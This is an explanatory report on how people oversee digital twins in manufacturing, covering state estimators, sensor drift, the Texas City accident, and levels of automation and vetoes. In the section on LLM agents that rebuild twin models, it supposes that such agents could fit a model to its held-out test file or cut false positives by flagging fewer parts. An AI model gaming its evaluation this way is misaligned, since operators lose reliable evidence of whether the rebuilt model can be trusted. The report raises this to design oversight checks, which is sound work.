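# Human oversight of digital twins in manufacturing

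## Digital twins, control systems and the operator's job

A digital twin is a computer model of a machine or production process that takes in live data from the original and can inform or change how the original runs. Manufacturers build twins of single machines, assembly lines and whole chemical or pharmaceutical plants. They use them to predict how a process will behave, work out how to respond and, in some plants, make the adjustment automatically. Human oversight of a twin means that people watch the process and the model together and decide when to follow or go against the model. Most of this work falls to the operator, the person who monitors and acts on the process during a shift, from a control room or on the factory floor.

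### What counts as a digital twin

Most definitions of a digital twin share three parts: a physical process, a model of it, and a link that carries data between the two. In a plant that makes a drug from living cells, the physical process is a tank of cells with its pumps and pipes. The model is a set of equations, a program trained on past batches, or a mixture of both, and it computes how temperature, nutrients and cell numbers change over time. The link carries sensor readings to the model and may carry data back. Grieves and Vickers (2017), in *Digital Twin*, trace this scheme to a slide that Grieves showed to an industry audience at the University of Michigan in 2002. The name came from planning work that Vickers co-led at NASA around 2010.

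Definitions of a digital twin differ on whether anything must travel back from the model to the plant, and how. A common scheme classifies systems by which data flows are automatic. A digital model has no automatic flow, so an engineer types in the numbers and reads off the result. A digital shadow receives data from the plant automatically but sends nothing back. A full digital twin has automatic flow both ways, so a change in the model changes the plant. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) illustrates the first two with a car: the design drawing on a computer is a model, and the dashboard that shows speed and mileage is a shadow. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues sorted the manufacturing literature this way in *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (2018) and found many models and shadows but few full twins.

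Under this scheme, if a twin recommends a lower temperature and an operator makes the change by hand, the twin becomes a shadow because the return flow is no longer automatic, even though the software and machinery are the same. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) avoids this problem. It makes two-way interaction central to the definition but allows the return path to run through automation, people, or both. *A Comprehensive Review of Digital Twin* (2022) takes a middle position. It requires automatic flow in both directions for control applications, but in maintenance the return path runs through the people who do the repair. This report uses the wider definition from here on because it suits the study of oversight better; the narrow one excludes most arrangements in which a person decides.

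In practice, people use "digital twin" loosely. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026), which concerns computing jobs and not factories, keeps the term "twin" for what it describes. By the paper's own definitions this is a shadow, because security concerns make direct control very unlikely. A buyer therefore has to ask whether a product sold as a "digital twin" can control equipment, such as a valve.

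A second classification sorts digital twins by life-cycle stage. A digital twin prototype exists before the physical thing does, and engineers use it to design and test. A digital twin instance belongs to one machine or process and tracks it in operation. A digital twin aggregate combines many instances, though the term's meaning varies by industry. Grieves and Vickers describe pooling data across many copies of a product, so that a sensor pattern that preceded failures in some can serve as a warning for the rest. Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025), in *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, apply the term to a drug plant, where an aggregate links the instances of successive steps, from growing the cells to purifying the product, so that staff can monitor the whole plant.

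Sources disagree about whether a virtual prototype of an unbuilt plant counts as a digital twin. Grieves and Vickers include it, since their definition covers a "potential or actual" product. Shahab and colleagues agree, arguing that the model need only be intended to correspond to something physical one day. This view has a practical advantage, because engineers can wreck a virtual plant as often as they like at almost no cost, and much of what they learn carries over into the model of the real one. The National Academies' definition is narrower and requires that data from the physical twin keep updating the model. ISO 23247, the international standard for manufacturing twins, supports the narrower view. As quoted in *What is a Digital Twin Anyway?* (2024), it requires a means of keeping the representation and an observable element of manufacturing converging at an appropriate rate, and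 an unbuilt plant has no element to observe.

How strictly one defines a digital twin changes how much of the technology one believes exists. Shahab and colleagues found that most published work on twins for biological drugs is at the prototype stage, with no real-time exchange of data with equipment. Under the stricter definition, most of that literature is about simulation. They also complain, fairly, that other authors use "digital twin" so loosely that industry often doesn't get what it expects, though their own usage is among the looser ones. Villegas, Macchi and Polenghi, in *Digital twins in manufacturing*, report the same confusion across manufacturing and blame it for misaligned expectations among adopters. Voas, Mell and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, also find no agreed definition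 and note that some companies advertise their software as "digital twin-compliant".

The dispute matters less to an operator on shift. A prototype may be useful for practice, but only an instance contains information about the tank's current state.

Digital twins vary a good deal in how current their information is. The Digital Twin Consortium, an industry body quoted by Voas and colleagues, requires only that the twin and the original be "synchronized at a specified frequency and fidelity". The National Academies' examples include both a wind farm under continuous control and an aircraft engine whose model gets new data after each flight. An operator needs to know how often a twin is updated, because "live" can mean every second or once a day.

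### Between the model and the machinery

A twin rarely interacts with a machine directly. It works through the plant's control system, the industrial computers that read sensors and drive valves, pumps and motors under programmed logic. The system's basic unit is the feedback loop, which works like a household thermostat. A sensor measures a temperature, and a controller compares the reading with a target value, the set point, and opens or closes a valve to reduce the difference. The cycle repeats, often every second or faster. A large plant has hundreds of such loops. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software commonly collects their readings and lets staff change their set points from one place. Shahab and colleagues cite a SCADA system that controlled a continuous production line for antibodies, from the bioreactor through virus inactivation to the final purification steps.

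The twin connects at this upper level. It receives readings over a standard industrial protocol, estimates what the sensors cannot measure, and computes a forecast or a better set of targets. If it is allowed to act, it usually changes set points, and the control loops below still move the valves. Hazardous plants commonly add a separate safety system, which shuts equipment down at fixed limits regardless of what the twin recommends.

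Some quantities are much easier to control automatically than others. Shahab and colleagues write that drug manufacturers routinely control the temperature of a cell culture automatically but have historically run product quality "open-loop", meaning that the plant follows its recipe and a laboratory tests the result. Those tests can take hours or days. Newer instruments, some of which read the chemistry of a liquid from the way it scatters light, are reducing this delay. But the US Food and Drug Administration's most advanced level of control, with real-time monitoring, automatic adjustment and immediate release of the product, is not yet widespread. An operator may therefore know the temperature to a tenth of a degree but have only the model's estimate of the drug's quality.

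Operators see and change the process through the screens, alarms and controls of the human-machine interface. *Engineering Automotive Digital Twins on Standardized Architectures* (2025) summarises ISO's reference architecture as an observable element of manufacturing, a digital entity that represents it, and a user entity that provides interfaces for monitoring or control. An operator in a control room cannot hear a pump labouring or feel that a pipe is warm. If the interface shows a measured value and a model's estimate in the same typeface, the operator may have no other way to tell them apart.

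A manufacturing twin can also represent operators. ISO's *Automation systems and integration* (2021), the first part of the standard, lists personnel among the elements a twin can model, along with equipment, materials and the product.

### One disturbance, from first sign to last check

A bioreactor is a tank in which living cells make a drug. In this example, the cells are bacteria growing at 37 °C. They give off heat as they feed, and cold water in a jacket around the tank carries it away. At two in the morning, a pump in the cooling circuit starts to fail.

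The operator first has to notice the weakening flow of cooling water, and one who watches only the temperature will notice it late. As the flow weakens, the controller holds the tank at 37 °C by moving the cooling valve from half open to fully open. The temperature begins to climb only when the valve can open no further. A twin that computes how much cooling the bacteria should need could flag the problem earlier, because the valve is further open than their growth explains.

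Next the operator has to *diagnose* the problem. The thermometer may be wrong, the bacteria may be producing more heat than usual, or the cooling may have weakened. A second thermometer shows whether the first is wrong, unusually high oxygen consumption would point to the bacteria, and if the neighbouring tank is also warming, the shared water supply is probably the cause. The twin can help compare these explanations, but it will also be wrong if it relies on the faulty thermometer. Diagnosis is much harder under pressure. Grieves and Vickers observe that people in a crisis often struggle to make sense of incoming information and sometimes do the wrong thing. They propose a simulation that runs ahead of the real process and shows where it is going.

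To *decide*, the operator weighs remedies with different drawbacks. Cutting the sugar feed reduces the heat within minutes but also slows growth and may reduce the yield. Starting the spare pump loses no product but needs a colleague on the floor. Waiting is reasonable if the temperature will level off by itself but ruinous otherwise. The choice depends on how much time is left, which a forecast can estimate. Shahab and colleagues propose that the system raise the alert and suggest actions, and that the operator draw on experience to choose among them.

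Then the operator has to *act*, in this case by switching the feed from automatic to manual, lowering the rate, and phoning the floor about the pump. If the feed stays in automatic, the control system may restore the old rate a moment later.

The last step is the *check*. The temperature should stop rising within minutes, and dissolved oxygen should go up because underfed bacteria use less of it. If neither happens, the diagnosis was probably wrong and the cycle starts again. If both happen, the operator restores the feed once the pump is running, returns the loop to automatic and records the deviation. Shahab and colleagues put the industry's average cost per deviation at $25,000 to $55,000, and say that losing product may cost more than $1 million.

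The operator needs situation awareness at every step, which means knowing the present state of the process, what it means and what will happen next. An operator can have one of these without the others. At ten past two, an operator might have known that the tank was at 37 °C but missed that the valve was nearly out of travel, and so not known that the temperature was about to rise.

The operator in this story is also a human in the loop, which means that a person's judgement is part of the decision cycle and not only a check after the fact. The feed does not change until somebody decides to cut it. If the twin had cut the feed at 2:05 and logged the change, whoever read the log in the morning would have reviewed the decision without taking part in it. The National Academies distinguish a twin that supports a human decision-maker from one that shares decisions with a person as a team. Several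 degrees of automation lie between advice and full control. The National Academies also mention the people who select the sensors and manage the models. Their choices affect everything the operator sees on the screen, but they are usually not there when the pump fails.

### When a wrong action can hurt someone

Many digital twins could be wrong for a week without endangering anyone. For example, Shahab and colleagues discuss a model that predicts how long quality-control work on a drug will take. If the prediction is wrong, a batch is late. Production becomes safety-critical when a wrong or missed action can injure or kill people.

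Workers are closest to the danger when a process fails. In the bioreactor, overheating mostly threatens the batch, because bacteria stop growing when they get too hot. But heat speeds up many chemical reactions, which then release more heat. If cooling fails, this can cause a thermal runaway, in which temperature and pressure climb until the vessel vents or bursts. Shahab and colleagues list runaways and explosions among the possible consequences of process deviations. The same pump failure can therefore be a financial problem in one process and an emergency in another, which leaves less time for the five steps.

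A toxic release can also harm people outside the factory. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, most of whom lived nearby.

The users of the product are the furthest away and the least able to protect themselves. A deviation can alter a drug without changing how it looks, and patients cannot check it themselves. Manufacturers therefore destroy any product whose quality they cannot confirm. At the American company Emergent BioSolutions, a staff error led to the destruction of 15 million vaccine doses, which Shahab and colleagues say cost $180 million.

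Shahab and colleagues write in their review that human error causes most deviations, although the industry survey they cite puts the share at about half for biological drugs. Such figures can encourage plants to replace operators with automation, but they cannot show how many deviations operators caught before they became serious, because those leave little trace. Automated systems also fail, through misread data, wrong configurations and anomalies that no designer foresaw, and the plant then needs somebody who can step in. The review also found that work on digital twins often overlooks that person.

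## How a twin produces its advice, and how the advice goes wrong

A twin produces a recommendation in five steps. Sensors measure the process, software estimates what they cannot measure, a model forecasts what will happen next, a test looks for faults, and a final calculation picks an action. An error in an early step usually carries through to the recommendation, which still looks like ordinary advice. To catch the error, an operator needs evidence that did not pass through the same steps.

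### From measurement to recommendation

In the bioreactor of the earlier example, thermometers and oxygen probes take readings every few seconds, but no probe directly measures the concentration of drug in the liquid (the titre). Engineers can fill such gaps with a soft sensor, a program that computes an unmeasured quantity from measured ones that vary with it. They build it by pairing old sensor records with laboratory results and fitting the relationship between them. Shahab and colleagues describe soft sensors that turn the light coming off a culture into concentrations of cells and nutrients, and others that estimate how much ice or moisture remains in vials during freeze-drying. The fitted relationship holds for cultures like those in the old records. If the plant changes its nutrient mix, the light may change for reasons unrelated to the cells, and the soft sensor will still produce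 an estimate, which may be wrong.

A twin usually combines its model with its measurements in a program called a state estimator, which Shahab and colleagues call the core of the digital twin. The simplest version follows one rule at every time step:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K, the gain, is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the new estimate is the model's prediction, and at 1 it is the sensor's reading. If the model predicts 37.0 °C, the thermometer reads 37.5 °C and K is 0.2, the new estimate is 37.1 °C. The Kalman filter, the standard method, calculates K from the size of the errors engineers expect in the model and the sensor. When several quantities are estimated together, K becomes a table of numbers, and a temperature reading can also correct the estimate of something no instrument measures, such as the moisture in a vial. One industrial soft sensor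 of this kind predicted titre 50% more accurately than a benchmark tool, according to the review *Applications of Machine Learning in Biopharmaceutical Process Development and Manufacturing* (2023).

To make a forecast, the twin runs its model forward from the latest estimate. To detect faults, it compares new data with the normal pattern. Most industrial systems learn that pattern from past records, often with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds which measurements usually rise and fall together. Such a test could catch the failing cooling pump in the earlier example because it checks the valve position and the state of the culture together.

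The last step may be a person who reads the forecast and decides. It may also be a calculation, and in advanced plants that is often model predictive control. The controller tries many sequences of future moves on the model, gives each a cost, and carries out only the first move of the cheapest sequence. Then it takes new measurements and starts again. In a simple form:

cost = sum of (predicted value − target)² + w × sum of (change in control setting)²

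The sums run over the steps of the forecast. Engineers choose the weight w according to how much they want to avoid abrupt moves, and the search covers only moves within set limits, such as a pump's top speed.

Suppose the target is 37 °C and the forecast has three steps. With no action, the model predicts 37.4, 37.8 and 38.2 °C, which gives a penalty of 2.24. A 10% cut in the sugar feed gives 37.3, 37.4 and 37.3 °C, and a 20% cut gives 37.2, 37.1 and 37.0 °C. If w is 0.005, the penalty is 0.84 for the smaller cut and 2.05 for the larger one, so the recommendation is a 10% cut. If w is ten times smaller, the recommendation is a 20% cut. The recommended cut has doubled although nothing in the tank has changed, and an operator who sees only "reduce feed by 20%" cannot work out why.

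Shahab and colleagues cite a controller of this type that steered both an antibody's titre and the sugar groups attached to it by adjusting stirring speed, oxygen and feed. Another, built on machine learning, managed feeding better than fixed rules did. The method's strength is that it changes several settings at once, but this also makes its changes hard to follow, and some operators switch such controllers off.

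### How models fail outside their data

Every step after measurement depends on the model, and every model's behavior differs somewhat from the real plant's. Engineers call this difference model-plant mismatch. Its usual cause depends on how the model was built.

A mechanistic model consists of equations from physics, chemistry and biology. It can make predictions for conditions that nobody has tried, as long as the equations still apply there, but it goes wrong when they omit something important or contain an inaccurate constant. A data-driven model fits patterns in past batches and needs no theory of how the cells work. Its predictions can be wrong outside the range of those batches because it has no data there to constrain them. A hybrid model uses equations for what engineers are sure of, such as conservation of mass, and learns the uncertain parts from data.

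The best-known comparison of hybrid and data-driven models in this field uses 81 fed-batch runs, in which staff add nutrients to a cell culture as it grows. According to Shahab and colleagues, the researchers trained their models only on runs with a titre below 580 mg per litre and tested them on runs above that. The hybrid model's error rose by 5 to 10%, while the error of the data-driven models rose by 50 to 80%.

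The difference is large, but the test was narrow. The data-driven models used partial least squares, a linear method, so the result is weak evidence of how a modern neural network would have performed. The high-titre runs also came from the same process working unusually well. A failing pump or a contaminated culture would create conditions much further from a model's training data, and a hybrid's learned part could fail there too.

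Under familiar conditions, the choice of model type matters less for accuracy. GEN's *How hybrid models could accelerate process scaleup* cites Mariana Albino, first author of a survey of this literature, as saying that all three types performed satisfactorily under such conditions in later work by the same group. The data-driven model needed 50 training runs, while the mechanistic one needed 10.

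In fault detection, Shahab and colleagues report that mechanistic models raise more false alarms and miss more faults than data-driven models, which they attribute to mismatch between the model and the real system. If a model always predicts a temperature half a degree too high, the constant gap between prediction and measurement looks like a fault. Engineers who widen the alarm limits to stop the false alarms will miss small real faults. Hybrid models have done better than either type at fault detection too.

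To judge a model's forecast, an operator most needs to know the range of conditions in its training data, which a screen can show beside the present values. If a culture has twice the highest cell density in that data, the operator should check the forecast against a laboratory sample before anyone acts on it. A low published error is weaker evidence that a forecast is reliable. Shahab and colleagues note that earlier models of the sugar groups on antibodies had overfitted, matching the quirks of their own data, partly because their developers had not properly separated the training data from the test data.

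### A thermometer that drifts

A bad sensor can make the estimate wrong even if the model is perfect. Suppose the tank stays at exactly 37 °C while the thermometer's reading rises by 0.02 °C at every step. The model correctly predicts no change, so each prediction equals the previous estimate. K is 0.2, and an alarm sounds if the measurement and prediction differ by more than 0.5 °C.

At the first step the gap is 0.02 °C, and the estimator closes a fifth of it. The remaining 0.016 °C and the next 0.02 °C of drift make a gap of 0.036 °C, and the one after that is about 0.049 °C. The gap grows until the fifth that the estimator removes equals the drift that the sensor adds:

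0.2 × gap = 0.02 °C, so gap = 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1 °C

The gap between sensor and model settles far below the limit, so the alarm never sounds. After 100 steps the thermometer reads 39.0 °C and the twin displays 38.92 °C, which is about 1.9 °C too high. The alarm misses this error because it measures only the gap, which the estimator keeps closing. If an automatic loop cooled the tank according to this estimate, it would chill the bacteria to about 35 °C while the screen showed 37 °C.

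A lower gain helps when the thermometer drifts. With K at 0.02, the gap heads towards 1 °C, and the alarm sounds at step 35, when the estimate is only 0.2 °C wrong. But if the tank itself were warming by 0.02 °C a step for a reason missing from the model, the low-gain estimate would fall almost 1 °C behind the true temperature, compared with 0.08 °C at the original gain. The alarm would again sound at step 35, because a drifting thermometer and a warming tank produce exactly the same gap.

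A second thermometer or the record of the estimator's corrections could expose the drift. A different type of thermometer is preferable, since two identical ones of the same age may drift together. When the model and the sensor are both sound, the corrections scatter around zero. Here every correction is upward, and after 100 steps they add up to 1.92 °C. An operator could see from a running total that something is wrong, but would need the second thermometer to tell whether to doubt the model or the sensor.

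### The level reading at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The accident did not involve a digital twin, but it is relevant because a wrong measurement misled experienced people for hours, and because the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) later reconstructed what was in the equipment.

Operators were restarting a distillation tower 170 feet tall. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid in and let none out, contrary to the startup procedure. The level instrument covered only about five feet near the bottom of the tower. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) sets its readings against the calculated level:

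| Time | Level on the screen | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.65 ft) | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 ft) | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8 ft) | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 ft) | 158 ft |

The reading fell as the tower filled because the instrument responded to the density of the liquid around it. Once the liquid had covered the instrument, heating made the liquid less dense, which lowered the reading. The instrument was also miscalibrated. Its settings came from data sheets that BP had probably not updated since 1975, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

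The operator at the control board reasonably expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false reading seemed plausible. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded but had failed, and the operator took its silence as confirmation of the reading. Nobody on the crew knew the level at which it was meant to sound. A sight glass, a window for seeing the liquid directly, was too dirty to read. When the pressure jumped at 12:41, the crew attributed it to overheating, which had happened in earlier startups.

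The best remaining evidence was the difference between the tower's inflow and outflow. At 20,500 barrels a day, the feed rate the CSB gives for about one o'clock, three hours of filling puts more than 2,500 barrels into the tower. But the control system showed inflow and outflow on separate screens and did not calculate the balance. It would be unfair to blame only the board operator, because the CSB blames failings throughout the company, including starting the unit despite reported faults in the level instrument and sight glass, and having operators work 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row.

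A twin might have raised an alarm and still displayed a badly wrong level. Between 11:16 and 11:50 the liquid rose by about 0.9 feet a minute. If an estimator had predicted this rise from the flows and corrected itself every minute against the faulty instrument, with K at 0.2, the gap between prediction and reading would have settled at about 4.5 feet, by the same arithmetic as before. That is nearly the instrument's whole span, and any sensible limit would have caught it. But the displayed estimate would have been about 12 feet when the tower was filled to 98 feet. An operator who got the alarm would have had to distrust the estimate as well as the instrument, and go back to the flows.

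### Old data, wrong settings, changed plants and tampering

Data can also be correct but out of date. If a network link fails and the screen keeps the last value, a stalled signal looks like a very steady process. Delay is not always a problem. *Digital twin lets operators supervise bottling equipment in laboratory test* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test at two Ecuadorian universities in which the twin displayed the machine's new state an average of 302 milliseconds after an operator's request. It completed 99 of 100 such cycles. The incomplete cycle would matter more to an operator than the average delay, because a screen that still shows the old state could mean that the machine did not move or only that the message did not arrive. A time stamp beside each value helps the operator tell which happened, as does the absence of the small flicker that live sensor readings nearly always have.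 Recommendations can also be out of date if the computer takes longer to find the best action than the process takes to change.

Configuration errors are harder to see because they are constant. Someone enters the density of the wrong liquid, or links the twin to the neighbouring tank's thermometer, and every later value is wrong in a consistent way, so trends look normal. Comparing the twin with a known state reveals the error. The twin should show an empty tank as empty and a tank at rest as being at room temperature. Operators can also check when a discrepancy began. If the date matches a software update or an instrument replacement, it makes sense to check the settings before the process.

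Sometimes the twin's settings were right, but the plant has since changed. *A dynamic evolution modeling method for system-level digital twin models* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2027) distinguishes parameter drift, mechanism alteration and structural mutation. In the bioreactor, scale building up on the cooling surface would be parameter drift, because the same equation needs a new constant. Switching to a different strain of bacteria would be mechanism alteration if the new strain needs different equations. Adding a second cooling circuit would be structural mutation, because the model lacks that part. The sign of a changed plant is a forecast that keeps missing in the same direction while independent instruments agree with each other.

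An operator can sometimes test a twin's predictions directly. De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues (2026), in *A digital twin should make a risky claim*, argue that a twin should be a model that people can update, test by intervening, and show to be wrong. During a shift, an operator could write down what the twin predicts for a small, safe change in cooling, make the change, and compare the result with the prediction. This gives better evidence than a month of steady running, when a model that merely repeated yesterday's values would also score well. But such a test is impossible in many emergencies, and the procedures for a licensed drug may forbid it.

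Tampering can imitate any of these faults. Shahab and colleagues warn that an operator called in during a rare failure may be unable to tell a malfunction from a cyber intrusion, which complicates the response. The Stuxnet worm, which came to light in 2010 after damaging uranium centrifuges in Iran, played recorded normal readings back to the control system while the machines ran outside their limits. An attacker who knows the alarm limit can also change the readings slowly enough to stay under it. In the drifting-thermometer example, a false drift of 0.1 °C a step never pushes the gap past 0.5 °C, but after 100 steps it has moved the estimate by 9.6 °C. Adding more screens doesn't help if the same network feeds them, because they will show the same false readings. The evidence has to come from outside the network, such as from a dial on the tank, a hand-held thermometer or a sample taken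 to the laboratory.

### When software rebuilds the model

All these checks compare the plant with a fixed model, but the models in some newer twins change. *Agentic digital twins* (Burr, Enzer and Shepherd, 2026) sorts twins by whether the model is static, adaptive or reconstructive. *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (San, Rasheed and colleagues, 2026) describes a general movement towards twins that learn and act by themselves.

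*Self evolution of hybrid data physics equipment digital twin* (2026) describes an adaptive twin that measures its own accuracy over a fixed period and retrains its model when it finds a discrepancy. This improved performance in a simulated robot. But it could do harm in a plant with a drifting thermometer, because a discrepancy doesn't show whether the model or the sensor is wrong. The twin might retrain on the false readings until its model reproduced them, and the one-sided corrections that could have exposed the drift would disappear.

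Gao and colleagues let software agents rebuild the model of a line that inspects parts and sorts out the defective ones. The agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They first assemble a graph of facts about the line from several data sources. When the task or the conditions change, they generate a new behaviour model, which describes what the machines do and in what order, and then rearrange the geometric model to match. This cut changeover and recovery time by 47% compared with conventional methods, and reduced false positives.

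The saving is valuable on a line that changes products often, because engineers would otherwise have to revise the twin by hand. But a fast recovery does not show that the rebuilt model is right, and a system can lower its false positives by flagging fewer parts, good and bad alike. An operator on such a line would want to know how many defects the system misses after each rebuild.

Another project suggests how much work a proper check takes. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) summarises a study in which agents wrote standard digital descriptions of 20 automation components from their technical documents, and human evaluators then checked 2,259 data fields for correctness. A check of that size is feasible before a plant starts up, but not in the middle of a shift. In *Digital Twin Builder*, Dziuba, Egorova and colleagues describe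 agents that build a twin from a plain-language description of a process, and they say that most existing systems of this type lack safety guarantees.

An operator cannot review a new model's equations or code during a night shift, but can check the model in other ways. The screen can show when the model changed and what prompted the change. The plant can keep a file of past events with known outcomes, including the night the pump failed, and test each new version on it before anyone relies on the model. The agents must have no access to that file, or they may fit the model to the test. The old version can run alongside the new one for a while, so that the operator knows to check the tank when their advice differs. The operator can also check either version against the balance of what enters and leaves the vessel, provided that the flow readings do not come from the twin. If the new version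 fails any of these checks, the operator needs a way to restore the last version that passed.

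## Who may act: advice, approval, veto and automatic control

Finding a fault in a twin's advice helps only if the operator has the authority to stop that advice from taking effect. Plants can divide this authority in five main ways, shown here for the bioreactor with the failing cooling pump.

| Arrangement | What the twin does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Forecasts that the tank will reach 38.2 °C | The feed stays as it is |
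| Recommend | Suggests a 10% cut, which the operator enters by hand | The feed stays as it is |
| Act after approval | Prepares the cut and makes it when the operator agrees | The feed stays as it is |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces the cut and makes it after a countdown | The feed drops |
| Act alone | Makes the cut and logs it | The feed drops |

Approval and veto can look almost the same on a screen, with one message and one button, but if the operator is on the phone and doesn't respond, the twin acts under veto and not under approval. The better choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. An unnecessary cut in the feed loses some product, while an unnecessary increase could overheat the tank. A plant could therefore let the same twin cut the feed unless the operator objects, but raise it only after the operator agrees.

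### Scales of automation

Since the 1970s, engineers have graded how people and computers share control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels while studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In the wording that later became standard, the computer gives no help at level 1 and suggests a single action at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the action if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At levels 7 to 10 it acts by itself, and these levels differ only in whether it informs the person every time, on request, when its program calls for it, or never.

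If a digital twin reports every change it makes in a plant, an operator can reverse a bad one, but if it reports only on request, the operator has to suspect a problem before asking.

A single number for the level of automation leaves out a good deal, because a job has several parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide it into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out, and each part can have its own level of automation. When a bioreactor's temperature is being controlled, for example, thermometers take readings automatically, but a technician still draws the sample that shows whether the drug has been damaged. The twin does nearly all the analysis, and the operator chooses the remedy. The control system then changes the feed automatically, but somebody has to go to the spare pump and start it.

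No single level describes that plant. It could change only the sensing by buying an automatic sampler, or only the decision and the action by giving the twin authority over the feed. But the parts affect each other. If the twin has no connection to the spare pump, its list of remedies may leave the pump out, and a hurried operator may choose from that list. The operator formally has full authority over the decision, but in that case the list limits it in practice.

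The scales describe who does what, but they are a much weaker guide to how well people will perform. In a reply to a critique of these models, Jamieson and Skraaning draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control and report that the models were of little use in predicting performance. A designer can use the levels to specify an arrangement precisely, but would have to test it with operators to learn whether it works.

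### A controller that can refuse

Even a twin that is allowed to act usually sends a request to the plant's controller, which can carry it out or reject it. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer. Its program can check that the machine is in a suitable state, that the requested value is within set limits, and that the sender has permission to change it. On a bottling line, for example, a PLC can ignore a command to fill when its sensor detects no bottle under the nozzle.

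When a command is refused, the operator needs to see that it was refused and why. Otherwise the refusal looks the same as a lost message, and the operator is likely to press the button again.

A PLC of this kind blocks commands that break its rules, but it will pass a mistaken command that stays within them. For example, a 20% cut in the sugar feed may be well within the limits, and the PLC cannot detect that the twin based it on readings from a drifting thermometer. Tighter limits block more of these errors but also more of the useful changes, so engineers have to decide how much harm a permitted command could do before anyone noticed.

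*Control systems*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes trips from interlocks in the separate safety systems of hazardous plants. A trip detects when the process has passed a set point related to its safe limits and returns the equipment to a safe state, for example by closing the feed valve. An interlock blocks control actions that could start a hazard, whether they come from a person or the control system. It releases once the dangerous condition has gone, whereas a trip should normally stay in force until somebody resets it, which gives people a chance to find the cause before production resumes.

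These systems stay separate because one fault could otherwise disable both the control and the protection. If the twin, the PLC and the trip all used the same thermometer, a reading two degrees low would lead the twin to add too much heat and would also keep the trip from working. Separation therefore has to cover sensors, wiring, power and valves as well as software. HSE also recommends using different technologies, since identical devices can fail in the same way, and has the same concern about shared maintenance procedures and staff. It prefers simple measures to complex ones.

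The layout in *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511*, a presentation of the international standard for safety systems in process plants, follows the same principle. It puts the control system, its alarms and the operator's supervision in one layer, and the automatic safety systems and mechanical protection outside it. A twin belongs in the inner layer. It can usefully read and display the state of a trip, but it should not be able to change the trip's limit or switch the trip off, because an error in the model could then remove the protection against that error.

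### The bottling experiment

The twin in the bottling test mentioned earlier works through a controller in this way. Jessica Ortiz, Víctor Andaluz and Marlon Llamuca of the Universidad de las Fuerzas Armadas ESPE in Ecuador ran the test with Christian Carvajal of the Universidad Tecnológica Indoamérica. Their study appeared in *The International Journal of Advanced Manufacturing Technology* in September 2026. Nordqvist describes the physical equipment as a laboratory module that transported, detected, positioned and filled bottles under the control of a Siemens PLC. The twin was a three-dimensional model of the module in Unity, a video game engine.

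An operator working in the virtual model could ask the machine to start, stop, reset or change its settings. The request travelled by MQTT, a messaging protocol, to the program Node-RED, which passed it to the PLC through OPC UA, a standard for exchanging industrial data. The PLC checked the request against its own logic before changing anything. The machine's new state then travelled back and updated the model.

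This cycle took 302 milliseconds on average. The request took 42 milliseconds to reach the PLC, and the process took another 180 to respond. That leaves 80 milliseconds for the return journey, close to the 78 that the researchers measured separately for updates from the machine to the model. More than half of the delay therefore came from the equipment, so a faster network would save little.

The completion rate of 99 in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, at 95% confidence. On a line where operators send 40 commands a shift, 5% would mean two failed cycles per shift. The laboratory network was also undisturbed, and commands are more likely to be lost when a network is overloaded or partly broken, which is often when an operator most needs them.

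The team also compared the twin with Siemens WinCC, a conventional human-machine interface. Twenty-six undergraduates with some knowledge of industrial automation did tasks with both. They took about the same time with each, but with the twin they made fewer operational errors and reported a lower workload.

All 26 students used WinCC first, so they had already practised the tasks before using the twin, and practice alone could have reduced both the errors and the effort. Having half of them start with the twin would have separated the effect of practice from that of the twin. The students also lacked an experienced operator's years of habit with conventional screens, and that habit might make an operator slower or more error-prone in a virtual model at first. The result justifies a better trial, and the team proposes one with industrial operators, several controllers, longer running times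 and disturbed networks.

The experiment gave the twin little authority. The twin displayed the machine and relayed the operator's requests, but the operator made every decision and the PLC could reject requests. The model reproduced the equipment's shape and operating states but did not simulate the physics of liquid entering a bottle. The study therefore supports using a twin to give commands, but it doesn't show whether people can supervise a twin that makes forecasts and proposes actions.

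### Whether there is time for a veto

The 302 milliseconds hardly matter to a person who needs several minutes to work out what is wrong. An operator's veto, or any other intervention, prevents harm only if

detection + diagnosis + action + process response < time to harm

Timing starts at the first signal the operator could notice, such as an alarm. Process response is the delay between the corrective action and its effect. For example, a hot tank keeps warming for a while after the feed stops.

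In a hypothetical reactor, two liquids combine and give off heat. The reactor's thermometer has drifted and now reads too low, so the digital twin increases the feed when it should reduce it, and an alarm on a separate thermometer sounds. The times below are invented and are in minutes.

| Situation | Detection | Diagnosis | Action | Process response | Total | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
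| The operator stops the feed from the control room | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| The feed valve sticks and a colleague closes another by hand | 1 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 20 |
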